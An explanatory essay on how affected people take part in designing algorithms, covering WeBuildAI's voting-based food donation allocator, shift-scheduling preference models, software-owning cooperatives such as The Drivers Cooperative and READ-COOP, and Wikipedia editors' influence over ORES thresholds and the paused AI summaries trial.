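The researchers left out each organisation's type and address, which might have hinted at its clients' race, gender or age and prompted biased answers. They also left out how quickly an organisation could hand out food, although people in the earlier study had considered this important. Participants could therefore decide how much each factor counted, which is more than most participatory AI projects allow, but the researchers made the final decision about which factors to include.

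### How choices became a personal model

A person's choices between pairs of options can show how much weight she gives each consideration. A nurse who would rather the clinic spend €400 on agency staff than have three late-earlies in the rota sets the penalty *p* for each one above about €133. If she changes her mind when the fees rise to €600, her value for *p* lies between about €133 and €200, and more questions would narrow the range.

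At 412 Food Rescue, a web application described two imaginary recipients and asked which should get the donation. Each participant answered 40 to 50 such questions in about an hour. The software assumed that people judge a recipient by a weighted sum:

score = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + β₃ × weeks since last donation + …

Each β shows how much a factor matters to that person and in which direction. The software looked for the weights that best fitted the answers and allowed for some randomness in people's judgement.

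Participants could also write rules by giving points to each factor, then test the rules on a few pairs and adjust them. Afterwards, 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their first model. Fifteen participants then compared their two models without knowing which was which and chose one to represent them. Ten chose the model the software had learned from their answers.

The researchers tested both kinds of model on 50 new questions. Among the 14 participants with complete results, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average and the explicit rules 78%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 94% for one participant to 56% for another, barely above the 50% expected by chance. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by some of the same researchers, had reported roughly 90% accuracy at an earlier stage.

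The form of the questions also affected the answers, so whoever designs the questionnaire has some power over the result. One employee favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote rules, but short drives when she chose between pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She kept the learned model because she judged that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A man from a recipient organisation kept his explicit rules even though they predicted only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers.

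### Voting, and how much each vote counts

For every donation, each personal model ranked all eligible recipients, and the software combined the rankings by Borda count. In each ranking of *m* recipients, the first gets *m* − 1 points, the second *m* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. The recipient with the most points in total ranks first.

Suppose a carload of bread could go to a nearby shelter, an after-school club a little further away, or a food pantry in a distant, poor neighbourhood. Three models vote on which one receives it.

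| | Shelter | Club | Pantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher's model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisation's model | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteer's model | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total with equal votes | 3 | 2 | **4** |
| Total with weights of 46, 24 and 19 | **111** | 70 | 86 |

With equal votes, the pantry gets the bread. The last row uses the weights that 412 Food Rescue's participants chose for these three groups. The shelter now wins, scoring 46 × 2 + 24 × 0 + 19 × 1 = 111 to the pantry's 46 × 0 + 24 × 2 + 19 × 2 = 86, although the groups' views on poverty and distance are the same. Whoever sets the dispatcher's weight therefore decides where the bread goes, because if the other two weights stay the same, the shelter wins whenever the dispatcher's is above 33.5.

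Fifteen participants proposed how much weight each stakeholder group should have, and the researchers averaged their proposals. All but one thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. Thirteen gave the most weight to the charity's staff, who knew the whole operation. Fourteen, including the participating donors, put donors last or joint last, because donors are no longer involved once the food leaves their premises.

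| Group | Models | Share of votes if all models counted equally | Share the participants chose | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

An employee's model thus had about five times as many votes as a recipient organisation's. Staff also kept the final decision. The software showed the dispatcher the 12 highest-ranked recipients and each group's average ranking of them. Nearly all participants approved of leaving the choice to the dispatcher, since a dispatcher might have information that the algorithm lacked.

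The voting rule probably mattered less than the weights. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models from the project equal votes and tested five ways of combining them on simulated recipients. The five methods performed almost identically. Their figures imply that even the participant who agreed least with the collective ranking agreed with it on nearly 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

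The result depended on participants having fairly similar views. When Baharav and colleagues kept only the two factors that divided people most, the worst-served participant agreed with the Borda ranking on about 9% of pairs. Because a fixed set of models votes the same way each time, a minority that loses once may keep losing. If the clinic's nurses were sharply divided over night shifts, a Borda vote could leave the same few nurses unhappy with every rota.

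### Results on past donations

The researchers tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation receives them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
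| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to a single organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas. The typical driving distance fell slightly, although the charity had feared that this would mean longer drives.

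These results came from a simulation and may overstate how well the algorithm would perform. The researchers excluded organisations that were closed or could not take a type of food, but a real dispatcher also needs somebody to answer the phone and accept the delivery. The Gini index also measures equality between organisations, not between the people they serve. One participant's after-school programme served 20 clients a month and another's food pantry served 500, so equal numbers of donations would have given each child at the programme far more food.

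The comparison also doesn't show that participation caused the improvement. Choosing recipients at random was more equal than the participants' algorithm, with a Gini index of 32, although it did not favour poor areas. A rule that the researchers or staff had written without consulting anyone would have been a more useful comparison.

Alexandros Psomas, who had worked on WeBuildAI, later helped build a system of that kind for truckloads of rejected food in Indiana. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes its rule. The software finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest her destination, then picks whichever has received less food per person it serves. The researchers chose this rule based on mathematical proofs and simulations. In the simulation for Indiana, food per person soon became almost equal across food banks, and drivers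 travelled on average 12% further than on their best route. The platform launched in April 2024.

The two tasks are too different for their figures to be compared, but the Indiana system suggests that an algorithm can share out food reasonably evenly without a vote. This was possible because the researchers had already decided that fairness meant equal food per person in need, whereas in Pittsburgh the participants had a say in the definition.

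### What participants said about fairness and trust

According to *WeBuildAI*, all the participants said that the charity's concern for fairness and its openness to different groups had increased their trust in the algorithm and the charity. Eight came to view the charity more favourably, some because they had experienced how hard the choices were. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, but she still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it.

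These answers show how participants felt about the process, and they gave them before the algorithm had allocated any real donations. The interviewers were from the team that built the algorithm, and participants with less patience for the project may have already left. The study had no comparison group of people who had only had the algorithm explained to them. One donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, but he could have come to trust them even if the algorithm were bad.

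The employees learned things that would have been useful for their decisions even if the charity had never switched the algorithm on. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. One employee realised that she had probably been hearing mainly from the volunteers who minded long drives. The employees also found that they disagreed about whether to favour mid-sized or large organisations.

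### What the charity uses now

The voting algorithm does not seem to have gone into lasting use. By 2019 the researchers had built a working version into the charity's software and planned to test it in the field. The charity's dispatchers now use Suggested Nonprofits, a simpler tool introduced in 2024 by Food Rescue Hero, a software platform for food rescue organisations.

Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* traces the tool to research with Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI project, and her colleague Jonathan Lynn. The tool first removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food. It then ranks the rest, moving up those that are near the donor or have not received anything for a while, and the dispatcher still makes the choice. The description does not mention personal models, votes or group weights.

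Travel time and the date of the last donation were also the factors the charity's staff had weighted most heavily in 2019. The other groups had given the clients' needs about as much weight as these two. Food Rescue Hero left out data on food insecurity, which it says are not available for all the areas where its partners work. That explanation is reasonable, but the current tool is still closer to what the staff wanted than to the algorithm the four groups built together.

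The tool may still have made the distribution fairer. Hannah Ridge, who works for Food Rescue Hero, reports in *People over algorithms* that the number of donations has doubled since the launch at the quarter of sites that had received the fewest. She gives no figures for the other sites or for the total volume of food. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, since sites tend to do better after an unusually poor spell.

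Ridge also defends leaving the decision to dispatchers. They may know, for example, that a community centre's manager collects her daughter from school at 2:30 on Tuesdays, so nobody will be there to accept a delivery.

### Shift workers who modelled their own preferences

Lee later applied the method to paid work. For *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (2021), Lee, Nigam and colleagues recruited 25 shift workers through Reddit and Facebook, many of them in fast food. Each worker built a schedule model of the shifts they wanted for themselves and a fairness model of which colleague they thought should get a shift.

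The fairness models predicted 84% of workers' choices, but the schedule models predicted only 56%. Workers had answered an average of 28 questions about schedules, and their preferences varied widely. Some wanted as many hours as possible, students often liked weekends, and parents tended to want weekdays.

Even so, 15 of the 25 workers preferred the learned schedule model to the importance ratings they had given at the start. They paid more attention to whether the weights looked right than to how well the model predicted their choices, so a worker's approval of her model is weak evidence that it would choose the shifts she wants. But the exercise helped some workers understand their own preferences. One woman had rated her total hours as very important, but after the comparisons she agreed that they mattered much less to her than working only on weekdays.

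Workers agreed more about fairness. Most wanted to reward colleagues who performed well and were reliable, which in the study meant turning up on time and rarely cancelling. At the clinic, such a rule would hurt the nurse with a chronic illness even if every nurse had an equal vote. A ban on using sickness records would protect her better.

The study did not use the models to schedule any real shifts. The researchers showed three managers screenshots and sample schedules, but no employer had to give up money or control to satisfy the workers' preferences. An employer can't make a scheduler lawful just by coding the rules into it. *Balanced Workforce* (2026) summarises a study by Lynn and colleagues, who argue that compliance also depends on how people use the software and on enforcement.

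Models like these may also miss much of what makes a rota fair. *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (2020) finds that healthcare workers often settle questions of fairness informally. A nurse may take a colleague's Sunday shift because he covered for her at Christmas, and the software would have no record of it. Preferences also change. If a nurse has a baby, the model she built last year may still put her forward for nights. IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, warns that models can become out of date and asks who is accountable when something goes wrong.

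### Language-model assistants

Recent projects with language models have involved staff mainly through interviews and joint design, without giving them votes. One such project built a tool that 412 Food Rescue itself has used since May 2025. *RescueLens* (2025) describes how the tool sorts volunteers' written feedback so that organisers can see which donors cause the most problems. In tests it found 96% of the relevant cases, and 71% of its flags were correct. The researchers interviewed organisers about how the tool helped them, which gave them much less influence than setting its objective would have.

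Journalists had a larger part in a 2025 project by Tseng and colleagues, which *Participatory AI* cites. They helped design a language model that journalists would control, and the work revealed tensions between general-purpose models and professional practice. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* page reports that Lee's group is exploring language-model tools with caseworkers who help homeless people. The group has also asked people to build models of how they would each choose applicants for a master's degree. Participants used these models to discuss why they disagreed, rather than to cast votes.

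*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) comes closer to the method used in Pittsburgh. It proposes that different groups could contribute their own AI models to a shared system, where the models could rank the options and vote by Borda count. The researchers did not put the voting into practice, and they themselves assembled and ran the systems they tested.

Borda voting would be harder to apply to an assistant that writes letters than to an algorithm that allocates food. The Pittsburgh models needed only eight factors, nearly all of them numbers, but no similar list captures what makes a good letter to a patient. The clinic's staff could compare pairs of draft letters instead. They would probably need to compare many more pairs than the food charity's volunteers did, and might have to start again when the vendor changed the model.

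## Cooperatives: what members decide when they own the software

The volunteers and recipient organisations who helped design the food charity's algorithm could not require the charity to use it. Members of a cooperative have more power, because they own the organisation and can replace the people who run it. But members vote on few software settings, and some cooperatives have found they cannot afford their own software.

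### From the general meeting to a software setting

A cooperative's members usually hold a general meeting once a year, where each has one vote. They elect a board and approve the accounts and major strategic decisions. The board makes smaller decisions itself or leaves them to managers, who direct the engineers or deal with the vendor.

If the clinic's sixty staff owned it as a cooperative, they might vote on whether to buy the rota assistant. The penalty for scheduling a late shift followed by an early one would probably not be on the agenda, so the practice manager would set it. A nurse who thought €100 too low could complain to the manager, as in any clinic that consults its staff. As a member, she could also propose a resolution at the next general meeting or stand for the board. A German works council, by contrast, can block a system for a while but has no power to replace the employer.

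Ownership also gives the nurse a reason to consider the cost. If a higher penalty means hiring more agency nurses at €400 a time, the money comes out of a surplus she shares with her colleagues.

### A taxi company that belonged to its drivers

The Drivers Cooperative launched publicly in May 2021 to compete with Uber and Lyft in New York. Each driver owned one share and had one vote. Staff also had two seats on the main board, according to *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026), a study based on 16 interviews and months of observation.

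Drivers had the most control over discipline. Ride-hailing companies can deactivate drivers by blocking the accounts they use to get work, and some drivers joined the cooperative after Uber or Lyft deactivated them. The cooperative set up a board to review deactivations. Drivers elected a separate Driver Board, which could certify new members, coach or discipline colleagues, and adopt the operating manual. Tortorici does not report how many cases these boards heard, so it is hard to tell whether drivers were treated more fairly than elsewhere.

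The Driver Board had much less influence over money and software. Its opinions on financial decisions were only advisory, according to Khafagy's *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share* (2024). Wikipedia's article *The Drivers Cooperative* says customers paid a fixed price that did not rise at busy times. Erik Forman, a co-founder and the first president, told the Aspen Institute that customers paid 5% less than on Uber while drivers earned 30% more. Neither Khafagy nor Tortorici mentions a members' vote on prices.

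The cooperative also guaranteed $30 an hour to drivers who attempted every trip on their route and arrived on time for the first. A driver who earned $100 from trips in a four-hour shift would get a top-up of 4 × 30 − 100 = $20. The cooperative needed to know drivers' hours to calculate the top-up, but it used Limosys, a dispatch program common among limousine firms, which recorded trips and not hours on the road. Staff filled the gaps with spreadsheets, and drivers later had to report their hours by phoning a call centre. Steven Suway, a former data engineer at the cooperative, told Khafagy that he had repeatedly warned Forman that the guarantee could not work on a large scale.

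The cooperative's leaders insisted that the guarantee was real and that they had since automated the payments. They said they had paid about $225,000 in top-ups between February 2022 and November 2023, which is 2.5% of the $9 million they paid for trips. Three drivers told Khafagy that they had still earned less than $30 an hour. The top-up total does not resolve this disagreement, because it does not show how many hours went unrecorded. Drivers might well have voted for the guarantee if asked, but a vote would not have made Limosys record their hours.

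In May 2023, 16 members of the Driver Board wrote a letter accusing Forman of financial mismanagement and asking the main board to remove him. The main board denied that the cooperative was losing money. Forman stepped down that October, but Mike Brown, a member of the Driver Board, thought the letter had achieved nothing. "It was like the drivers were powerless," he told Khafagy. In December the new leaders declared a state of emergency and extended their own terms by three years, although the bylaws did not mention any such power. Members elected a new board in September 2024.

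### The cost of building an app

By then the drivers had also lost their app. The cooperative had wanted its own software from the start and spent $600,000 on it in 2022 alone. Engineers in New York charged $150 to $200 an hour, while drivers earned roughly $20 to $40, so many drivers wanted to spend less on technology. The engineers complained of overwork, and most of the technical team resigned in the summer of 2022, blaming the leadership. Forman blamed a class divide and said the engineers had refused to answer to drivers.

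The app could not handle shared rides. It also did not produce proof of completed trips, so the brokers who subcontracted work to the cooperative could withhold payment. In December 2023 a driver wrote in an internal chat that engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month, about as much as the cooperative had left after paying its drivers.

The cooperative eventually stopped paying for the Google service that the app needed. Forman and some engineers kept developing the software through a separate company and offered it to drivers in other cities. Tortorici describes the result as "a cooperative without an app, and an app without a cooperative". By the summer of 2024 fewer than 50 drivers were working full-time in New York, mostly carrying disabled passengers under a public contract. They still owned their company but were getting their trips through Limosys again.

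Tortorici thinks the cost of the app played a decisive part in the decline, though he accepts that he cannot separate it from other causes using a single case. Khafagy's interviewees put more of the blame on Forman. Better bylaws might have given drivers more control over the spending, but engineers would have been just as expensive.

The New York cooperative had reconnected with its app by September 2025, according to Tortorici. Its sister cooperative in Colorado launched in 2024 with the same technology and suspended service the following April because of technical problems. Denver7's *Drivers Cooperative Colorado relaunches with new app and expanded services* reports that the cooperative later relaunched with a new app.

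### Sharing software, or only data

Small cooperatives can split the cost of software by sharing it. CoopCycle is a federation of bicycle delivery cooperatives that use the same program to manage their deliveries. CoopCycle's *Empowering Riders, Redefining Delivery* explains that each member has one vote and that salaried developers follow a plan based on the needs members express. Members contribute 2% of their revenue from deliveries made through the platform, so a cooperative that earns €5,000 a month from these deliveries pays €100.

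The federation's income does not pay for many developers. Eurofound's undated profile *CoopCycle* reports 70 cooperatives with between 200 and 300 workers in total. If each cooperative earned €5,000 a month, the federation would receive €7,000 a month, enough for perhaps one or two salaries. At the time of the profile, it had about 30 volunteers and two employees, one of them full-time. Members could therefore wait a long time for a new feature even if they all agreed on it.

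CoopCycle also uses its ownership of the code to control who may run it. CoopCycle's *Coopyleft* summarises the licence, which allows cooperatives and non-profit associations to use the software but excludes conventional companies. A company that is becoming a cooperative has up to four years to finish. An older page, CoopCycle's *Un bien commun*, adds that users must put their riders on a payroll, under an ordinary employment contract or through an umbrella company. A works council could hardly impose such conditions on every company that uses its employer's software. But the page credits the licence to CoopCycle's legal team, so the licence may not have begun as a members' decision. The licence also prevents the federation from earning money by licensing the software to conventional delivery companies.

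Eurofound's figures imply an average of three or four riders per cooperative. A group that small can settle who takes which delivery by talking. Its riders have less say over the shared program, because their cooperative is only one of many in the federation. Fare, a ride-hailing federation in the United States, lets its local branches control one important setting, their prices, according to TriplePundit.

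The Driver's Seat app recorded drivers' time, mileage and pay while they worked for companies such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash, and showed them which company was paying best in their area. The DRK Foundation, which supports social enterprises, describes a plan to sell the pooled data to local and state governments. Users could become members, share in the profits and serve on the elected board, according to the Rockefeller Foundation.

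Through the board, members could influence what happened to their data, but Uber still decided which trips to offer them and what to pay. The cooperative also struggled for money. Its entry in the Platform Co-op Directory, last updated in March 2024, lists only ten members and gives its stage of development as "reflection and introspection". It is unclear whether the cooperative still operates.

### Archives that own a text-recognition AI

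READ-COOP, based in Innsbruck, develops and runs its own AI. Its product, Transkribus, turns images of old handwriting into searchable text. Universities developed Transkribus with €10.6 million in EU grants and founded the cooperative in 2019, when the grants ended. The cooperative had 261 members by October 2025, according to *Cooperative AI in the Archive* (Terras), and its website still offered the service in 2026. The main account of how the cooperative works is *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025). Most of its authors are board members.

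Some members have more votes than others. An individual pays €250 for one share and gets one vote. An institution gets one vote for every four shares, up to five votes, so an archive that spends €5,000 on 20 shares has five times as many votes as a historian. The owners are mainly people and institutions that use the software, and a cooperative of users can face the same conflicts with its staff as any other employer. Of the 36 staff in October 2024, only seven employees and two freelancers were members, although the board must include at least two employees. Earlier that year the cooperative had cut its workforce slightly to reduce personnel costs from 85% of turnover to 70%.

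Members vote on the statutes, policies and financial matters. Staff build the models and choose the technology, but they interview members about their needs and show them mock-ups of new features before programming starts. Staff also consulted members before changing prices. Andy Stauder, then managing director, called this "direct democracy", but Terras and colleagues do not report a vote on prices.

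The cooperative trained a model for Dutch handwriting on 18 million words from members, including Amsterdam's city archive, with their consent and with credit. Hollywood's writers failed to get such terms for training data. The cooperative may also use private data from people who use Transkribus without joining to improve models that benefit others. It tells these users so, but they have no vote unless they buy a share. In 2024, there were about 1,000 user accounts for every member.

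Nobody, including members, can download the models. Terras and colleagues argue that publishing them would let large AI companies copy the service and destroy the cooperative's income. Thibault Clérice, who reviewed their article and works on a rival system, found this hard to reconcile with their praise of transparency. He pointed out that until 2024 the terms of service had promised users they could export models they had trained. The cooperative then removed the promise, as far as he knew without telling users. Terras and colleagues replied that anyone can join and vote on how the cooperative uses its technology, but did not say whether members had voted on removing the promise.

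Transkribus has survived the end of its grants, which many research projects do not. It is less clear that members' votes improved it. On average it misread about 5% of handwritten characters both in 2019 and in the latest figures, although it now handles more kinds of text. Clérice attributes much of its growth to being first on the market and to the difficulty of leaving, since users cannot take their models elsewhere. Another reviewer, the platform cooperative scholar Trebor Scholz, praised READ-COOP but called it "an aberration" that could not serve as a blueprint, partly because few cooperatives start with such large grants. *The cooperative governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Mannan, Pek and Papadimitropoulos, 2025), an outside study, draws design principles for other cooperatives from the case, but it relies on documents and published research and does not measure results.

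### Who turns up

Terras and colleagues report attendance at READ-COOP's annual general meetings, counting members who sent a proxy.

| Year | Members | Members present | Share of members | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 55 | 34 | 62% | 82% |
| 2021 | 87 | 49 | 56% | 69% |
| 2022 | 113 | 41 | 36% | 54% |
| 2023 | 147 | 58 | 39% | 51% |
| 2024 | 209 | 61 | 29% | 36% |
| 2025 | 255 | 75 | 29% | 41% |

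They call this engagement exceptional, and it is high compared with earlier research, in which at least 95% of cooperative members took no part in governance. But their average of 42% gives the small early meetings as much weight as the larger recent ones. Across all six years combined, 37% of members attended. The share of votes present is always higher than the share of members, which suggests that institutions with several votes attend more often than individuals.

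Growth alone may not explain the decline. Bunders (2023), in *Silicon law of oligarchy*, surveyed 418 members of four Italian platform cooperatives and found no effect of size on participation, though an effect would be hard to detect with only four cooperatives. Members took part less if they felt less attached to the cooperative or had weaker ties with other members. Attachment could explain the figures at READ-COOP if later members joined more for the service than for the cause. In a survey of its members, seven of the 34 who replied gave the discount as a reason for joining, and only three wanted to influence the cooperative's direction.

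Bunders also found that human capital, roughly members' education and skills, made no difference to participation. This is encouraging for drivers who worry that they know too little to take part, although judging an engineer's estimate is harder than attending a meeting. Many drivers in New York did not know how hard the app was to build until the money was nearly gone. A German works council can bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense, but a drivers' cooperative has to pay for advice out of its own earnings. *Governance and Technological Challenge in Digital Solidarity Economies* (2025) describes a similar problem in South Korea, where a community transport platform broke down because it lacked expertise, resources and real participation by residents, despite the country's legal protection for cooperatives and advanced digital infrastructure.

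Participation also takes time. The New York Driver Board met most Tuesdays, often for hours, and Khafagy reports that some meetings turned into shouting matches. A driver who could have been earning $30 an hour gives up $90 to attend a three-hour meeting. Robert Sanchez, a member of the board, asked for pay and later resigned. Forman said that the board's members had been paid since 2022, but Brown told Khafagy in 2024 that he had received nothing.

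Large established cooperatives could afford both engineers and paid meetings. Scholz thinks cooperative banks, some of which have billions in annual revenue, may have more potential than small start-ups. He adds that many are cooperatives in name only, so their money would not necessarily give members a say over AI.

None of these studies compares a cooperative's software, or its effects on workers, with those of a similar conventional firm. Terras and colleagues cite a five-year survival rate of 80% for cooperatives, compared with 44% for companies, but this covers cooperatives of all kinds, most of which do not develop software. Tortorici has identified more than 60 platform cooperatives that are no longer active. Some New York drivers told him that the cooperative had improved their earnings and working conditions, while one of Khafagy's interviewees said that drivers barely made $15 or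 $16 an hour after expenses. Many drivers work for several apps, so researchers could compare the same person's hourly pay, waiting time and deactivations at the cooperative and at Uber.

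## Wikipedia: volunteers who set thresholds and stopped a feature

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have controlled some of the site's AI settings more closely than New York's drivers controlled their app, although they do not own the software as cooperative members own theirs. Editors have set the confidence score a program must reach before it undoes an edit. In June 2025, their protests also led the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, to pause a test of AI-written summaries within nine days.

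### Who decides on Wikipedia

The Foundation is a non-profit that owns the servers and employs engineers. Volunteers write the articles and make the rules about content in open discussions, and each language edition has its own rules. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) explains that the Foundation's staff stay out of editorial decisions except in rare cases, such as content that breaks US law. Neither group can order the other to do work, whether that is volunteers checking an article or engineers building a tool.

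Volunteers write bots, which edit automatically, and gadgets, which change the site's interface for people who switch them on. Neither generally needs the Wikimedia Foundation's approval. On English Wikipedia, a group of volunteers decides which bots may run and can shut down one that acts against the community's wishes.

This freedom is most useful to people who can program and have time to spare. Almost all the early tools were made by or for "vandal fighters", who try to remove damaging edits as quickly as possible. Tools for mentoring newcomers lagged well behind. When Wikipedia's popularity soared between 2005 and 2007, patrollers came to rely on automated predictions and standard warning messages, using tools that volunteers had configured for themselves. Halfaker and Geiger blame this impersonal treatment of newcomers for a steady decline in the number of editors.

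### How editors shaped ORES

The Foundation launched ORES in 2015 to let more people take part. Halfaker led its development. The service scored each new edit for how likely it was to be damaging, usually in about a second. Editors were saving 290,000 edits a day across all languages, so a patroller checking ten a minute would have needed 483 hours to review one day's edits. A model that let patrollers skip the safest 90% would cut this to about 48 hours.

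Editors labelled many of the examples used to train the models. They marked which past edits were damaging, without seeing who had made them. In early discussions, patrollers said they wanted to treat a vandal very differently from a beginner who had broken a rule by mistake. The labelling form therefore also asked whether each edit was made in good faith, and ORES got a separate model to predict this.

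Communities could also report errors. On Italian Wikipedia, an editor called Rotpunkt set up a page where patrollers listed good edits that ORES had marked as damaging, and within hours they were sorting the mistakes by type. One type involved the word "ha", which means "has" in Italian but which ORES treated as laughter, a common sign of vandalism. The engineers removed it from the Italian list of suspicious words, and the model clearly improved.

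A more serious complaint was that ORES was biased against people who edit without an account. The engineers tested this by giving the model the same edits again as if anonymous users had made all of them, and it flagged nearly every one. Another type of model could still separate good edits from bad in the same test, which gave the engineers a way to reduce the bias.

These corrections are good evidence that participation improves systems, because the engineers say they would probably have missed both errors. A change on Basque Wikipedia is harder to judge. Editors there thought that a model for rating articles gave too much weight to category links, so the engineers removed that factor. The new model did slightly worse on formal tests, but editors reported that it matched their idea of quality better. Since quality can't be measured independently of somebody's judgement, their approval may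 be the best evidence available.

The engineers still had to approve every model, and there were never more than three paid staff and three volunteers to do the work. Outsiders could also struggle to get errors fixed. *ORES-Inspect*, a proposal for an auditing tool, points out that critics must collect enough wrong predictions, show that the errors form a pattern, and then persuade the system's designers to act.

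### Two thresholds for the same edits

ORES supplied the scores, but somebody else usually decided what to do with an edit that scored 0.3 or 0.9. Suppose a Wikipedia receives 1,000 edits, of which 40 are damaging. A volunteer's bot can flag every edit that scores at least 0.9, or every edit that scores at least 0.3. The results below are invented, but the share of damaging edits is close to that in the test data for an English model, where 743 of 19,445 edits (just under 4%) were damaging.

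| | Threshold of 0.9 | Threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits flagged | 10 | 120 |
| Damaging edits caught | 9 | 30 |
| Damaging edits missed | 31 | 10 |
| Good edits by newcomers wrongly flagged | 1 | 60 |
| Good edits by experienced editors wrongly flagged | 0 | 30 |

The lower threshold catches 21 more damaging edits but wrongly flags 59 more edits by newcomers. If the bot undoes every edit it flags, the lower threshold is better only when leaving one damaging edit online is worse than undoing about 2.8 good edits by newcomers (59 ÷ 21). Counting good edits by experienced editors as well raises the figure to 4.2.

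Testing the model cannot show whether that trade-off is fair. An editor who looks after articles on living people may think a single false accusation is worse than ten disappointed newcomers. An editor who recruits newcomers may expect most of those who are disappointed never to return. The two could agree on every number in the table and still choose different thresholds. A more accurate model would make fewer errors of both kinds, but somebody would still have to decide how to balance those that remained.

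The answer also depends on what the software may do alone. If it only puts flagged edits in a queue, a patroller can check all 120 in twelve minutes, and most of the newcomers will never know their edits were flagged. Halfaker and Geiger suggest that a tool for patrollers might use a threshold that catches at least 75% of damaging edits, while a bot that acts alone might need to be right at least 90% of the time. On English Wikipedia, the patrollers' setting let them skip about 88% of edits, although fewer than a quarter of the flagged edits were damaging.

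A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia launched PatruBOT, which automatically undid any edit above a certain ORES score. The threshold was much too low, and confused editors began asking the ORES team why the system rated their work poorly. Editors then checked the bot's decisions together on a wiki page and agreed that it was making too many mistakes, and a volunteer administrator blocked it. Its successor, SeroBOT, has a higher threshold.

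Few of the people in that discussion needed to know how the model worked, because they could look at an edit and judge whether the bot should have undone it. Their participation changed the configuration and probably helped newcomers, but Halfaker and Geiger do not report how many good edits each bot undid or how much more vandalism got through afterwards.

A badly chosen threshold can annoy experienced editors too. After engineers changed the settings for Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, the software marked edits by trusted users as very likely damaging. One user complained on the Foundation's public task tracker that half his watchlist was now red (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2017).

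Dutch Wikipedia editors avoided such surprises by making their tool optional. They first rejected an AI model for rating articles, arguing that an algorithm could not measure what they cared about. They agreed to a trial once they learned that the model could use Dutch data and standards, and that only people who switched it on would see the ratings.

### What replaced ORES

The Foundation has replaced ORES with a newer service called Lift Wing. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop*, Lift Wing also runs the old models, but the Foundation recommends new ones called Revert Risk as more precise. These estimate how likely editors are to revert, or undo, an edit.

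The change has helped smaller communities. ORES needed a separate model for each wiki and covered only about 33 of some 330 wikis, whereas one of the new models works in any language. But a shared model leaves each community less room to define damage. A single score for how likely an edit is to be reverted also does not distinguish vandalism from beginners' mistakes. If patrollers used to undo newcomers' edits too readily, a model that predicts reverts may flag too many of those edits as well. People who build tools with the new scores still have to choose a threshold.

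### The dispute over AI summaries

Editors had less influence over Simple Article Summaries, a plan to offer short AI-written versions of articles in plain language. *Simple Article Summaries*, the Foundation's MediaWiki page on the project, justifies the plan by noting that most articles are long and written well above the reading level of the average adult. Volunteers have written simpler encyclopedias by hand, but only in a few languages.

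The Foundation did consult some editors. In August 2024, participants at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference, discussed using AI to present existing articles in new ways. They saw potential in the idea. They also wanted some editor control over the text, clear labels on AI-generated content, and little extra work in advance.

It then tested the summaries on readers. In October, eight people tried a prototype with a summary of the article on dopamine. They found it useful and trusted it highly. In December, people who had chosen to install a browser extension saw summaries on 10,198 page views and opened 825 of them, about 8%. Three-quarters of the 101 responses to a question about usefulness were positive, but these people were probably keener on new features than most readers.

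The next step was a two-week trial on Wikipedia's mobile site in June 2025, for a small percentage of readers who opted in. The Foundation would count it a success if readers opened more than 4% of the summaries and did not spend less time on the site or view fewer pages. It did not list accuracy or readers' understanding among its measures of success.

A survey was also to ask editors in four languages how they wanted to add, remove and check summaries, though many editors had never agreed to have them. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Summaries* scheduled the survey for 27 May on English Wikipedia, six days before the Foundation announced the trial there. The conference session had taken place earlier, but the few dozen people who attended could not speak for a community that makes its decisions on wiki pages.

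Dozens of editors replied to the announcement on 2 June, nearly all of them angrily. Some feared that the summaries would contain errors or bias. One editor objected that each summary would put the work of a single unreliable author, which nobody else could edit, above an article that many people had corrected. A yellow "unverified" label on each summary did not reassure the editors. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes another editor, who was proud that Wikipedia had become "a byword for sober boringness" and feared lasting damage to its reputation. Articles already begin with an introductory summary written by editors.

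The Foundation paused the trial on 11 June, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Halts AI-Generated Summaries After Editors Warn of Credibility Harm*. Its spokespeople admitted that it had not consulted the community enough, and it promised not to release any AI features until editors had a clear process for moderating them. Whitwam (2025), in *“Yuck”: Wikipedia pauses AI summaries after editor revolt*, writes that testing had already begun, so some readers may have seen the summaries.

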